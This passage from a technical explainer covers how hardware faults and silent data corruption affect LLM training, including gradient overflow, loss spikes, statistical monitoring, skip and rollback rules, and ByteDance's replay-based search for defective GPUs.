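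*Training nGPT* (2026) goes further and clips each gradient entry separately by limiting how much its $v$ can grow in one step. If $v$ can at most double, the bad gradient of 10 in the example is clipped to 0.32. The jump is still as large as about 22 normal steps, but the stall nearly disappears because the correct gradient produces 71% of a normal step from the start.

### Why an infinite norm discards everyone's work

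Clipping multiplies the gradient by the threshold divided by the norm. To compute the norm, the software squares each entry, and the usual 32-bit format cannot hold numbers above $3.4\times 10^{38}$. A single entry above about $1.8\times 10^{19}$ therefore has a square that overflows to infinity, and so does the norm. The clipping factor becomes

$$\frac{c}{\infty} = 0,$$

and every entry of the gradient becomes zero.

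By this point all-reduce has already averaged the workers' gradients, so the zero removes every worker's contribution, including those from workers with no fault. Altenbernd and colleagues saw infinite norms when they injected certain faults on a single GPU, and they point out that in a large run one faulty chip could waste the work of thousands of chips.

When the gradient is zero, the optimizer still takes a step. Because $m$ keeps 90% of its old value, the parameters keep moving in their previous direction at about 90% of the usual speed. One such step does little harm beyond losing that batch's contribution. If the fault recurs at every step, the updates shrink toward zero and the model stops learning, even though the training program reports no error.

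An infinite gradient entry has a more visible effect. Clipping multiplies it by zero, which produces NaN, and a NaN in one parameter soon spreads through the model's calculations. Leaving out clipping doesn't solve the problem, because the overflowing square then enters $v$ directly. That average stays infinite, so AdamW divides by infinity at every later step and the parameter never moves again. In one of Altenbernd and colleagues' runs without clipping, training stalled completely after a single corrupted gradient.

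### Flipping bits in real training runs

Altenbernd and colleagues tested how computation errors affect small Llama-style models as a whole by flipping bits inside the GPU's matrix multiplications during training. Their tool changed a bit in one input just before an instruction ran and restored it afterwards, so only the instruction's result was wrong.

Flipping a number's exponent bits, which set its order of magnitude, measurably affected the loss, but flipping its sign bit or the bits that hold its digits made no noticeable difference.

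The location of the fault also mattered. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused a small spike in the loss, which disappeared at once. One of them raised attention scores to as much as $10^{20}$ without lasting harm to the loss. Faults in the backward pass were far more damaging. They raised the gradient norm from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$. The updates then became unusually large, and the loss rose over the following steps before settling slightly above its old level.

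In the main experiment, the models trained for 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps. In a third set of runs, the software recomputed the latest step whenever it detected a suspicious update.

| Parameters | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
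| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The fault-free runs reached the faulty runs' final loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. With roughly 100 faults, that is an average of 30 to 40 steps of lost progress per fault.

This average probably overstates the effect of an isolated bad step, because the researchers had chosen the two multiplications where faults did the most harm. In a separate test on the smallest model, they injected one fault at step 500 and measured the loss at step 1,000. A fault that lasted one step left the loss at 4.30, the same as without any fault, while one that lasted nine steps raised it to 4.35. Frequency mattered even more. The loss was again 4.30 with a fault about every 1,000 steps, but it was 4.77 with one every ten steps and 7.38 with one at every step. The optimizer can apparently recover from a bad gradient if it has enough clean steps before the next one.

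Recomputation worked because it replaced the bad step instead of trying to compensate for it later. But the researchers switched the fault off during the repeat, and a real chip might fail again.

### Damage that fades and damage that lasts

A large jump in the loss does not necessarily mean lasting harm. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of two models with about 130 million parameters. Faults struck 1% of the steps, and each corrupted 100,000 numbers. The researchers measured the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between repeated fault-free runs.

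Of all the faults in the forward pass, those in attention's queries and keys did the most lasting damage, leaving the loss furthest above normal at the end. Attention gives each position in the text a query and a key, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much weight the second position gets. A corrupted query shifts weight to the wrong words. The result is still a weighted average of ordinary values, so its size is normal and the loss barely moves at first, but the model then learns from a calculation that gave weight to the wrong words.

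Faults in the values that attention averages, or in the feed-forward blocks, put huge numbers directly into a layer's output, and the loss jumped. Later normalisation layers shrank the numbers again, and the following clean updates repaired most of the damage. The pattern held when Xia and colleagues made faults ten times rarer, moved them to another layer or changed how many numbers they corrupted. It is less clear why the wrong updates from queries and keys persist longer.

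"Lasting" also has a narrow meaning here, because the runs continued for only about 800 to 950 steps and new faults occurred during that time. We can't tell from this experiment whether the damage would have faded over the next 10,000 steps.

Faults in the backward pass caused similarly large damage in almost every component. The size of the gradients mattered more than their location.

### Why a flipped bit enlarges small gradients

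Bfloat16 stores the size of a number as a power of two, $2^{E-127}$, multiplied by a value between 1 and 2. The exponent code $E$ has eight bits, worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the bit worth $w$ adds $w$ to $E$ if the bit was 0 and subtracts $w$ if it was 1. The number therefore changes by a factor of

$$2^{w}\ \text{ if the bit was 0}, \qquad 2^{-w}\ \text{ if it was 1}.$$

A gradient of 0.01 has the exponent code $E = 120$, or 01111000 in binary. The bit worth 16 is already 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536 and makes it practically zero. A gradient of 0.000001 has $E = 107$, or 01101011. The same bit is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536, to about 0.066. Very small numbers have small exponent codes, with zeros in more of the high-value bits, so flips enlarge them more often.

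An error that enlarges a gradient is more harmful than one that shrinks it, because a gradient that grows 65,536 times can dominate the update and inflate $v$. Shrinking a gradient to effectively zero removes only its own contribution.

Xia and colleagues use this asymmetry as a defence. They multiply the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount, and divide the gradients by $2^{15}$ before clipping, so the update is unchanged if no fault occurs. During the backward pass, the gradient of 0.000001 then has an exponent code of 122, or 01111010, and flipping the bit worth 16 shrinks it. The method cannot protect the highest exponent bit, which is 0 for every number below 2. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the number by $2^{128}$.

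In tests on models with 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, roughly half of the faults struck the forward pass and half the backward pass. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, scaling alone removed 98% of the final damage in one model and 95% in the other, while recomputing only the queries and keys removed 2% and 7%. So most of the total damage in this test came from the backward pass, as in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, even though queries and keys are the most vulnerable part of the forward pass. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, the run with scaling alone ended in infinite values. Keeping those runs close to normal required all of Xia and colleagues' protections together.

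### Faults that keep coming back

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated division between the two passes. The team simulated defects in an NVIDIA GPU's circuit design, recorded the patterns of wrong numbers that escaped detection, and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs on 16 GPUs. In each run, one GPU had a recurring fault.

At each layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's parameters and another that it passes back to the previous layer. Faults in the parameter gradients did little harm, since averaging over 16 GPUs and over past steps diluted them. Faults in the gradients passed between layers crashed about 60% of the runs at high fault rates, and so did faults in the forward pass. Averaging dilutes these errors too, but only after they have spread to other layers.

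The disagreement with Altenbernd and colleagues about the forward pass may arise because they flipped one chosen bit at a time, whereas the simulated defects often corrupted patches of neighbouring numbers.

Most runs finished without much damage. For the smaller of the two models in bfloat16, 67% of runs ended with perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, within 1% of the fault-free value. Another 27% crashed, and 6% finished with a larger change. Perplexity did not detectably change when faults affected at most 1% of steps, but it got worse when they affected 5% or more.

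Some runs with normal perplexity still produced weaker models. Tyagi and colleagues tested the larger model on predicting missing words in children's books and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell even in runs whose loss had recovered from spikes or had never visibly changed.

### When a different model is not a worse one

The parameters in these runs also moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run, as they did on the defective machines that Ma and colleagues studied. A single disturbance can cause this drift, even without a continuing fault. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on identical data and disturbed one network in each pair once. Changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. They performed about equally well, but a blend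 of their parameters had a higher loss than either network.

The same disturbance had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large disturbances still separated the networks. Most of these networks were small image classifiers, so the timing may differ for language models. For some language models, longer pretraining even made fine-tuning more sensitive to a disturbance.

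Distance from the fault-free parameters is therefore a poor measure of harm, especially early in a run. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults that began earlier raised perplexity more. But the faults recurred until the end of training, so runs in which they began earlier also had more faults.

### From small models to large runs

No experiment with injected faults used a language model with more than about 1.3 billion parameters, and the K2 Team's largest model has almost 300 times as many. Ma and colleagues trained larger models on real defective machines, but these still had only several billion parameters. The injected faults were also far more frequent than real ones. Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about every 100 steps, and Xia and colleagues injected one at almost every step in their main tests, while Google confirmed hardware corruption in about one step in 6,700.

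Scale could change the results in either direction. Averaging over more workers dilutes small errors further, but it does little against huge ones. Large models also train for far longer, so small effects have more time to build up or fade. The public evidence from frontier runs is mostly incident counts, because few teams would knowingly keep a faulty chip running to measure the harm.

As a rough guide, a run of 450,000 steps would have about 68 corrupted steps at Google's rate. If each led to 40 lost steps, the upper end of Altenbernd and colleagues' estimate, the run would lose about 2,700 steps, or 0.6%. Nobody has tested whether large models lose that many steps per fault. An average also doesn't show rare, severe cases, such as the late loss spike that ruined a model on one of Ma and colleagues' defective machines.

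## Can monitoring tell corruption from ordinary training noise?

Researchers who inject faults can compare the damaged run with a fault-free one. A team training a large model has only one run, so it has to compare each reading with recent readings from the same run. This is enough to spot a sudden jump, but healthy runs have sudden jumps too, and some of the worst errors don't cause any.

### What teams watch

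Besides the loss and the gradient norm, teams can track the size of the updates, the model's logits and its scores on test questions. Logits are raw scores that the model converts into proportions that add up to 100%. Attention logits determine how much weight each position in the text gets, and output logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

| Signal | Useful for | Misses |
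|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Sudden failures to predict text | Bugs and backdoors that leave ordinary predictions intact |
| Gradient norm | Very large errors | Errors in a few entries, or a wrong direction at normal size |
| Size of updates and parameters | Training that has stalled | Wrong updates of normal size |
| Logits | Growth that can end in instability | Errors that leave their size normal |
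| Evaluation scores | Lost abilities | Anything the tests don't cover |

The forward pass computes the loss before the optimizer takes its step, so a bad update cannot raise the loss until the next step. The gradient norm is available before the optimizer applies the update, in time to block it.

Whether the norm gives any earlier warning is less clear. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that large jumps in the norm often preceded loss spikes. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team tested this and found little warning. During the first 210,000 steps, a rise of one standard deviation in the norm's logarithm over ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9, but rises 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable effect. On the path that led to the final model, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps in this period, so even after a ten-step rise of that size, the chance of one starting at a given step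 was only about one in 1,300. The team also suspects that the rise just before a spike may already be part of it.

The parameter norm, a measure of the parameters' overall size, can reveal a stall. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, says that the norm stopped changing when the learning rate fell below 0.0000015. The suspected cause was that the updates had become too small for the number format.

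Evaluation scores can reveal damage that doesn't show in the loss, as in Tyagi and colleagues' runs with normal perplexity but lower accuracy. However, these scores arrive late. The K2 Team usually kept one checkpoint every 5,000 steps for evaluation, so if scores dropped from one checkpoint to the next, the damage could have begun at any of the thousands of steps between them.

### How a healthy run produces spikes

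Adam, the method behind AdamW, can cause a loss spike with no fault and no unusual text. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, show this with a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. The gradient is $\theta$ itself, and the loss is lowest at zero. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the gradients shrink and so does $v$. The factor $\alpha/\sqrt{\hat v}$, by which Adam multiplies its averaged gradient, therefore grows. Eventually the steps overshoot zero by more and more each time. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this happens when

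$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\hat v}} > \frac{2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} = \frac{38}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameter moves. Here $\lambda = 1$, and in the experiments the loss spiked when the factor reached about 38, whatever the learning rate.

Larger gradients should raise $v$ and shorten the steps again. But $v$ is a slow average, and it can keep falling after the gradients have started to rise. Lowering $\beta_2$ makes $v$ respond faster, and Bai and colleagues found that this reduced spikes. It does not eliminate them, since the K2 Team used 0.95 and still had many.

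A spike can also end because the parameters reach a more stable region. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model with two parameters that starts on a steep part of the loss. Its updates overshoot, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the parameters settle in a flatter region where the same learning rate works. It is still not known whether spikes in large runs arise this way.

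Growing attention logits are another suspected cause. If two positions have logits of 1 and 0, attention gives them 73% and 27% of the weight. With logits of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995%, so the second has almost no effect. Many developers, including those of OLMo 2, therefore normalise the queries and keys before computing the logits.

Growing output logits can ruin a run after a long healthy period. Adding the same number to every output logit should not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, but rounding can erase those differences. Logits of 3.2 and 3.9 make one token twice as likely as the other. If both grow by 300, bfloat16 rounds the resulting 303.2 and 303.9 to 304.

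Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, traced a type of late failure to this rounding. They trained two 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens with different learning rates. The loss curves were nearly identical for most of the run, then the model with the higher rate got steadily worse and never recovered. In smaller models, lower precision in the last layer made the failure happen earlier, while 32-bit numbers prevented it even though the logits kept growing, so large logits alone are not proof of trouble. The models were small, and the researchers chose high learning rates to provoke instability.

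Unusual batches can cause spikes too, but they rarely explain them fully. The OLMo 2 developers found that the same repeated text could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one. Leaving such text out of the loss removed many gradient spikes, but not all. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered brief spikes and restored the optimizer state, new spikes came later. An unusual batch may only trigger a spike that was already about to happen, and finding one does not rule out a faulty chip.

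### How common gradient spikes are

Huang and colleagues measured spikes in individual gradient entries. They divided each value by the entry's average size over the run,

$$\text{score}(g_i) = \frac{|g_i|}{\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{j=0}^{T}|g_j|},$$

and counted a spike when the score exceeded 50. For an entry with an average size of 0.001, any value above 0.05 counts.

The study covered the first 1,000 training steps of models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, from two model families and on two datasets. Spikes appeared in all types of layer, and were especially common in normalisation layers. Cleaner text and two of four known remedies reduced the number of spikes, but nothing eliminated them. These counts may not apply to later training, because the start of training is unusual. For the K2 Team's largest model, for example, learning-rate warm-up lasted 4,500 steps.

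Isolated jumps in the norm of the whole gradient are also normal. *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimizers, found them in about one in 10,000 steps in some models with a simplified form of attention, and training still converged. The learning rate affects when loss spikes occur. The K2 Team's smallest model, whose learning rate fell throughout training, had 91% of its loss spikes in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% in the runs with a constant learning rate.

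### Three ways a spike can end

*Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) sorts loss spikes into those that recover quickly, those that recover slowly and those that never fully recover.

Quick recoveries are common. A 13-billion-parameter test model that preceded BLOOM had many spikes, some of them huge, and all recovered quickly. To compare spikes, the K2 Team used the score

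$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t},$$

where $y_t$ is the loss and $m_t$ its recent median. $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from that median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation if the noise follows a normal distribution. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5. During the first 210,000 steps of the largest model, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer. In one of them, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step.

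Slower recoveries can take hundreds of steps. BLOOM's main run took 200 steps to recover from its only spike. During one excursion in the K2 Team's run, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still high when the team abandoned that branch, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered.

Sometimes the loss spikes and never returns to its earlier trend. One attempt at training a 104-billion-parameter model began to recover from a spike and then diverged. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes sudden, lasting rises in loss, after which training continued but the model no longer converged.

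When an engineer sees the first high loss reading, they cannot know whether it is the start of a brief spike or a lasting rise. The shape of the loss curve does not identify the cause either, because injected hardware faults have produced both.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one step in 100,000 is corrupted. An alarm catches 90% of these steps and also goes off at one healthy step in 1,000. A run of 450,000 steps then has 4.5 corrupted steps on average, and the alarm catches about 4 of them. It also goes off at about 450 healthy steps. The share of real alarms is

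$$\frac{4.05}{4.05+450} \approx 0.9\% .$$

A higher detection rate would barely help. Even if the alarm caught every corrupted step, only 1% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000 steps. At Google's rate of one confirmed corrupted step in 6,700, about 12% of the alarms in the example would be real. Only 6% of the steps that Google's own checks flagged had hardware corruption.

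Using a normal distribution to set the limit underestimates how often spikes will exceed it. Normally distributed noise would exceed five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million steps. The K2 Team counted 154 spikes above that level in the 450,000 steps that led to the final model.

Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms only if the signals give false alarms at different times. Two independent alarms that each go off falsely once in 1,000 steps would do so together once in a million steps. But the loss and the gradient norm often jump together in healthy runs, so requiring both removes far fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

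How many false alarms a team can accept depends on how it responds to them. Repeating 450 steps to check them adds 0.1% to the run. Returning to the latest checkpoint 450 times, with checkpoints 250 steps apart, would lose about 125 steps each time, or an eighth of the run in total.

### Adding up weak evidence

A lasting fault may change a reading too little to stand out at any one step. The cumulative-sum test, a standard tool in industrial quality control, adds up the evidence over many steps. It compares two probability distributions for the reading $x_t$: $p_0$ for healthy training and $p_1$ for training with the fault. The running score is

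$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right),$$

starting from zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold $h$.

The score is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of evidence. A reading that is 2.72 times as likely with the fault as without it adds one nat, and one that is 1.105 times as likely adds 0.1. Readings that fit healthy training better lower the score, but never below zero. Without this floor, a long healthy period would push the score so low that a later fault would take far longer to detect.

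If the readings are independent, false alarms are on average at least $e^h$ steps apart. One false alarm per million steps therefore requires a threshold of at most

$$h = \ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8 \text{ nats}.$$

If the fault adds 0.1 nats of evidence per step on average, reaching the detection threshold of 13.8 nats takes about $13.8/0.1 = 138$ steps. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by 2.3 nats and adds 23 steps to the delay.

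For normally distributed noise, 0.1 nats per step corresponds to a shift of 0.45 standard deviations. In the K2 Team's run, the loss typically fluctuated by about 0.012. Under these ideal conditions, the test could detect a lasting rise of just 0.005 in about 140 steps.

The calculation depends on assumptions that real runs break. It requires a fault that persists from the step where it begins, so it does not apply to a single corrupted update. It also requires the engineer to know both distributions, but the healthy one changes with the training text. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small open model, the training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 and 250 billion tokens because the mixture of text varied. The model was still improving, since its loss on held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61 over the same period, but a test on the training loss would have raised an alarm.

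Ordinary spikes can also cause false alarms. The K2 Team's early spikes had a median peak 17 standard deviations too high. With the settings above, one such reading adds 7.5 nats of evidence, and two in a row set off the alarm. An engineer could cap the evidence from each step at one nat, so that a four-step spike adds at most four, but would then have to recalibrate the threshold.

A score that adds up readings over time cannot detect a fault that does not affect those readings. BLOOM's clipping bug left the loss looking normal, so adding up loss readings would probably not have exposed it.

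### Rules that act automatically

Published runs mostly use simpler rules. The monitor in *K2-V2* returns the run to a checkpoint only if every loss in a window is above one limit and the largest is above a higher one. This rule ignores single bad steps and losses that stay slightly high for a long time. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, the window was ten steps and the limits were 0.97 and 1.2. The monitor ran every 30 minutes, so a bad stretch could continue for a while before the monitor responded.

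Fixed limits on the loss become outdated. The limits in this run suited the first 210,000 steps, by the end of which the loss was near 0.88. After the team changed the mixture of text, the ordinary loss was about 1.0, so healthy steps would exceed the lower limit unless someone adjusted it.

The monitor can also get stuck in a loop. Near step 200,520, the run returned to the same checkpoint more than forty times because the spike kept recurring. Training moved on only after an engineer chose an earlier checkpoint. The K2 Team deliberately left such loops possible, as a sign that a person needs to decide.

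Skipping a step uses less compute than going back to an earlier checkpoint. The optimizer in *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer*, from OLMo-core, the training library for the OLMo models, skips a step if the loss or gradient norm is too far above its recent average. The default threshold is six standard deviations above the average over the previous 128 steps. A skip triggered by the loss may come too late, because an earlier update may have caused the rise.

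The code keeps the outlier in its record, which makes the rule less sensitive afterwards. A reading 20 standard deviations above the average roughly doubles the calculated standard deviation. For the next 128 steps, a reading has to exceed the average by about 12 times the old standard deviation to trigger another skip. This avoids a long series of skips but could let a second fault through.

*OPEN-1B* instead used a fixed limit and skipped five steps whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5. This happened twice in the run, skipping ten steps in total. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the developers of the Ling models lost less text because they put the data from a skipped step back into later batches at random. They also lowered the learning rate if the spike continued.

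SPAM, an optimizer by Huang and colleagues, compares the square of each gradient entry with $v$, which Adam already stores. It reduces entries that are far too large to a limit and keeps their sign. At regular intervals it also resets $m$ and $v$ to clear the effects of earlier spikes, then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

The number of skipped steps understates the harm to the model if a rule keeps rejecting the same kind of text. When Chen and colleagues excluded just the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss from training, the visible spikes disappeared but the model learned less well, so a smoother loss curve does not prove that a rule has helped.

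### Is a spike that recovers harmless?

Many teams treat brief spikes as harmless, and some direct evidence supports this. *BioMatrix* (2026) tested checkpoints of its biological models from before and after each prominent spike. Held-out loss was nearly the same, and later checkpoints continued to improve. But a model normally improves between checkpoints, so an unchanged loss could hide a little lost progress.

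Spikes have also done little harm to larger models when they were short. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM360 K2* that brief spikes hardly affected their 65-billion-parameter model, but spikes of more than 100 steps were destructive, so they rolled the run back to avoid the long ones. The Ling developers also found little harm from narrow spikes, but wide ones sometimes reduced test results almost to chance.

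Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping limits the damage, because gradient norms are usually large during a spike. In a long spike, some gradients are small enough not to be clipped. This can be only part of the explanation, since AdamW rescales the gradient after clipping.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Huang and colleagues, who got a better model by removing spiked entries, even though the loss had shown only small bumps. *OLMoE* (2024) also warns that clipped gradients may hurt a model because they are no longer the true gradients. Its developers switched to a type of normalisation with fewer gradient spikes and got a better model, although training ran 15% slower. This evidence is weaker because the new normalisation may have helped in other ways.

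The findings are compatible if one brief spike does too little damage to measure but the damage from many spikes adds up, as it did with the injected faults in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments.

Even when a spike leaves the model unharmed, its cause may remain. A defective chip can cause a brief spike, stay in the run and fail again much later, as one of ByteDance's GPUs did.

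## How do engineers find the cause of an anomaly?

The simplest test is to return to a checkpoint, run the same steps again and see whether the anomaly comes back. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which engineers started ten runs from one checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the third or fourth, which made the engineers suspect a faulty chip. It spiked again in four of the remaining six, at completely different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause a spike at the same step each time. The engineers halted training, took the suspect machines offline and found a defective GPU.

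One or two clean repeats would have proved little. If each run has a 60% chance of spiking, two clean runs in a row happen 16% of the time, so an engineer who had stopped after the fourth run might have thought the problem was gone.

The changing steps were not proof either, because a healthy run can be close to instability, and then tiny rounding differences may determine when a spike begins. To rule this out, engineers need runs that repeat exactly.

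### Hardware faults that look like bugs

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, all with confirmed silent corruption. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 had interrupted live training, in some cases with what looked like an ordinary software error.

In one case, the program divided each token's number by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder. The remainder must be smaller than the vocabulary size, but a faulty GPU returned a larger one. The program crashed a few lines later, when it tried to look up a token that does not exist. The error message pointed to a line of code that had no bug. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug in such cases and suspect the hardware only when they run out of other ideas.

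Suspecting the software first is often reasonable. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts a month of incidents by cause, in jobs that used more than 2,000 GPUs. Users' code caused 41 of the 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. But infrastructure, which includes networks and storage as well as GPUs, caused 21 of the 26 incidents in which a job hung, meaning that it stopped making progress without an error. Infrastructure also caused three of the four cases of NaN, though four cases are too few to establish a rate.

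### Why standard tests miss defective GPUs

Tests before the GPUs entered service found only 25% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more of them over time.

The paper attributes the faults to wear. The vendor's analysis suggests that constant heavy computation puts electrical stress on the circuits and slowly changes their resistance. Wear in service can't explain the quarter of the faults that testers found before the GPUs were put to use. The other faults are dated from when someone noticed them, so a defect that only unusual inputs trigger could have been there from the start. Because faults may develop in service or go undetected at first, testing a GPU once when it is new is not enough.

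Even repeated tests would miss many defects. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found 30% of the defective GPUs in ByteDance's production cases. GPU-Burn, a stress test that repeatedly multiplies matrices, found 20%. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, found 37.5%.

A year earlier, also at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues put the same NVIDIA tool's detection rate at 70%. Each figure depends on which GPUs earlier screening had removed, as do the results Lei and colleagues got from the vendor's tests.

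Four of the 23 GPUs first failed in ordinary matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues tested four such GPUs in six number formats. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, but each made errors in at least one other format. They would all have passed a stress test that multiplied only bfloat16 matrices. Other GPUs first failed in attention, normalisation or the code that sends tokens to different parts of the model.

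Engineers could not identify defective GPUs from temperature, clock speed or memory error counts, which looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Some defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time the engineers replayed the computation that had triggered the alarm, while the rarest fault appeared about once in 100 million replays.

### The spike comes after the error

Corruption may begin many steps before the loss jumps. Zheng and colleagues recorded the tensors on defective GPUs during training and compared them with correct values. The tensors contained errors well before the loss visibly changed.

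In a test with artificial faults, only 16% of the faults showed up in the loss, on average 127 steps after they occurred, and 17% showed up in the gradient norm, after an average of 109 steps. An engineer who examines only the step where the loss jumped may therefore find that every calculation in it was correct, given the parameters it started from.

Checking the tensors directly is slow. The added running time depends on how often the software condenses the numbers into a hash:

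| Where the software computes hashes | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% |
| After each layer | 36.6% |
| After each operation | 683.9% |

Close inspection can also make a fault occur less often. Two defective GPUs made fewer errors under heavy recording. Similarly, the machine in Ma and colleagues' study rarely failed when they paused to compare every block. Zheng and colleagues also saw NaNs that had not appeared in the original run, which made the diagnosis even harder.

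### Why the order of addition matters

To compare two runs bit for bit, engineers have to make sure that healthy GPUs give identical results. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum.

Take the numbers 256, 1 and 1. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even numbers. If a GPU starts with 256 + 1, the exact result is 257, which it rounds to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again:

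$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 256 + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 256 .$$

If it adds the two small numbers first, nothing is lost:

$$256 + (1 + 1) \;\rightarrow\; 256 + 2 \;\rightarrow\; 258 .$$

Formats with more digits reduce these differences but don't remove them.

The order of addition can change because some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the chip's parallel threads finish. It can also change when a network card fails or a connection slows down, because the communication library may then combine gradients differently. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same job on five network layouts, the losses differed.

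The loss differed more between runs on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs than between runs on 64 healthy GPUs and 64 GPUs that included a defective one. Engineers therefore can't save money by repeating a large run on a small cluster and comparing only the losses.

ByteDance's software makes training deterministic by using the same algorithm for each operation every time, adding gradients in a fixed order, and keeping its communication settings even if the network changes. Training still involves random choices, such as the order of the data, but the software can reproduce them exactly. ByteDance leaves the deterministic settings on during normal training because a replay with different settings would not repeat the original calculation.

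Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per step, while debugging took 70% less time. ByteDance's engineers also had to rewrite some GPU operations by hand, and the step time doesn't include that work. A team with different software might also have to accept slower operations.

An exact replay narrows down the cause in several ways:

| What happens in the replay | Likely cause |
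|---|---|
| The same anomaly returns, bit for bit, on any machines | Data, rewards, software or training settings |
| Results differ only when a particular GPU takes part | A defective GPU |
| Results differ, but on different GPUs each time | A bug that depends on timing or on what is left in memory |
| The anomaly does not return | A one-off error, or a fault too rare to show up in the replay |

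### Searching in two phases

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, a system that uses exact replay to find a defective GPU among thousands. In these runs, each worker is a group of GPUs that together hold one full copy of the model. The group is divided into stages, each with a few consecutive layers. SDCHunter first finds the suspect worker, then the defective GPU within it.

1. After an anomaly, SDCHunter divides the workers into two halves. Both halves load the same checkpoint and process the same data, so each worker in one half has a twin in the other that should produce identical numbers.
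2. The workers repeat the steps that led to the anomaly. Whenever one stage passes numbers to the next, the software computes a hash of them.
3. SDCHunter compares the hashes of each pair of twins. Suppose worker 3 and its twin, worker 7, agree after the first stage but not after the second. One of them has made an error in its second stage.
4. Two results that disagree do not show which one is wrong. If there is no majority, a third copy on spare machines repeats the work, and the odd one out is the suspect.
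5. Training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint without the suspect worker.
6. Away from the main run, the suspect worker and a healthy one replay the faulty step. This time the software hashes every intermediate tensor, finds the first one that differs and looks up which GPU produced it.
7. Engineers run NVIDIA's tests on that GPU. If it passes, they replay the same work on it many times until the error returns.

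The first mismatch in step 3 is the important one. At the end of the training step, all-reduce averages the wrong gradient with the others in the same half. From then on, every worker in that half has different parameters from its twin, so all the hashes disagree.

Hashing only at the stage boundaries slows the replay by less than 4%, and ByteDance needed to replay fewer than 100 steps in its cases. Training resumed within an hour, and finding the exact GPU took less than one more hour. Offline debugging had previously taken several days.

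Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time they submitted the paper. They also report 100% coverage of real cases, but they could count only confirmed defects, and SDCHunter was one of the main ways of finding them. The test with artificial faults is more informative because the researchers knew where every fault was. SDCHunter detected 91% of those faults, on average three steps after they occurred.

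Comparing the copies' hashes assumes that at least one copy is healthy and that two faulty copies don't make the same mistake. Both assumptions are reasonable for rare hardware defects, but a software bug affects every copy alike. If the anomaly returns and all the hashes match, engineers look at the data and the code, where a tool such as TrainCheck may help.

### The cost of chasing a rare fault

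A replay can expose a fault only if the fault occurs again. Zheng and colleagues estimated what this costs from the records of ByteDance's on-call engineers. The estimate for diagnosis uses the replay method that the company had before SDCHunter. Both costs are shares of a complete training run:

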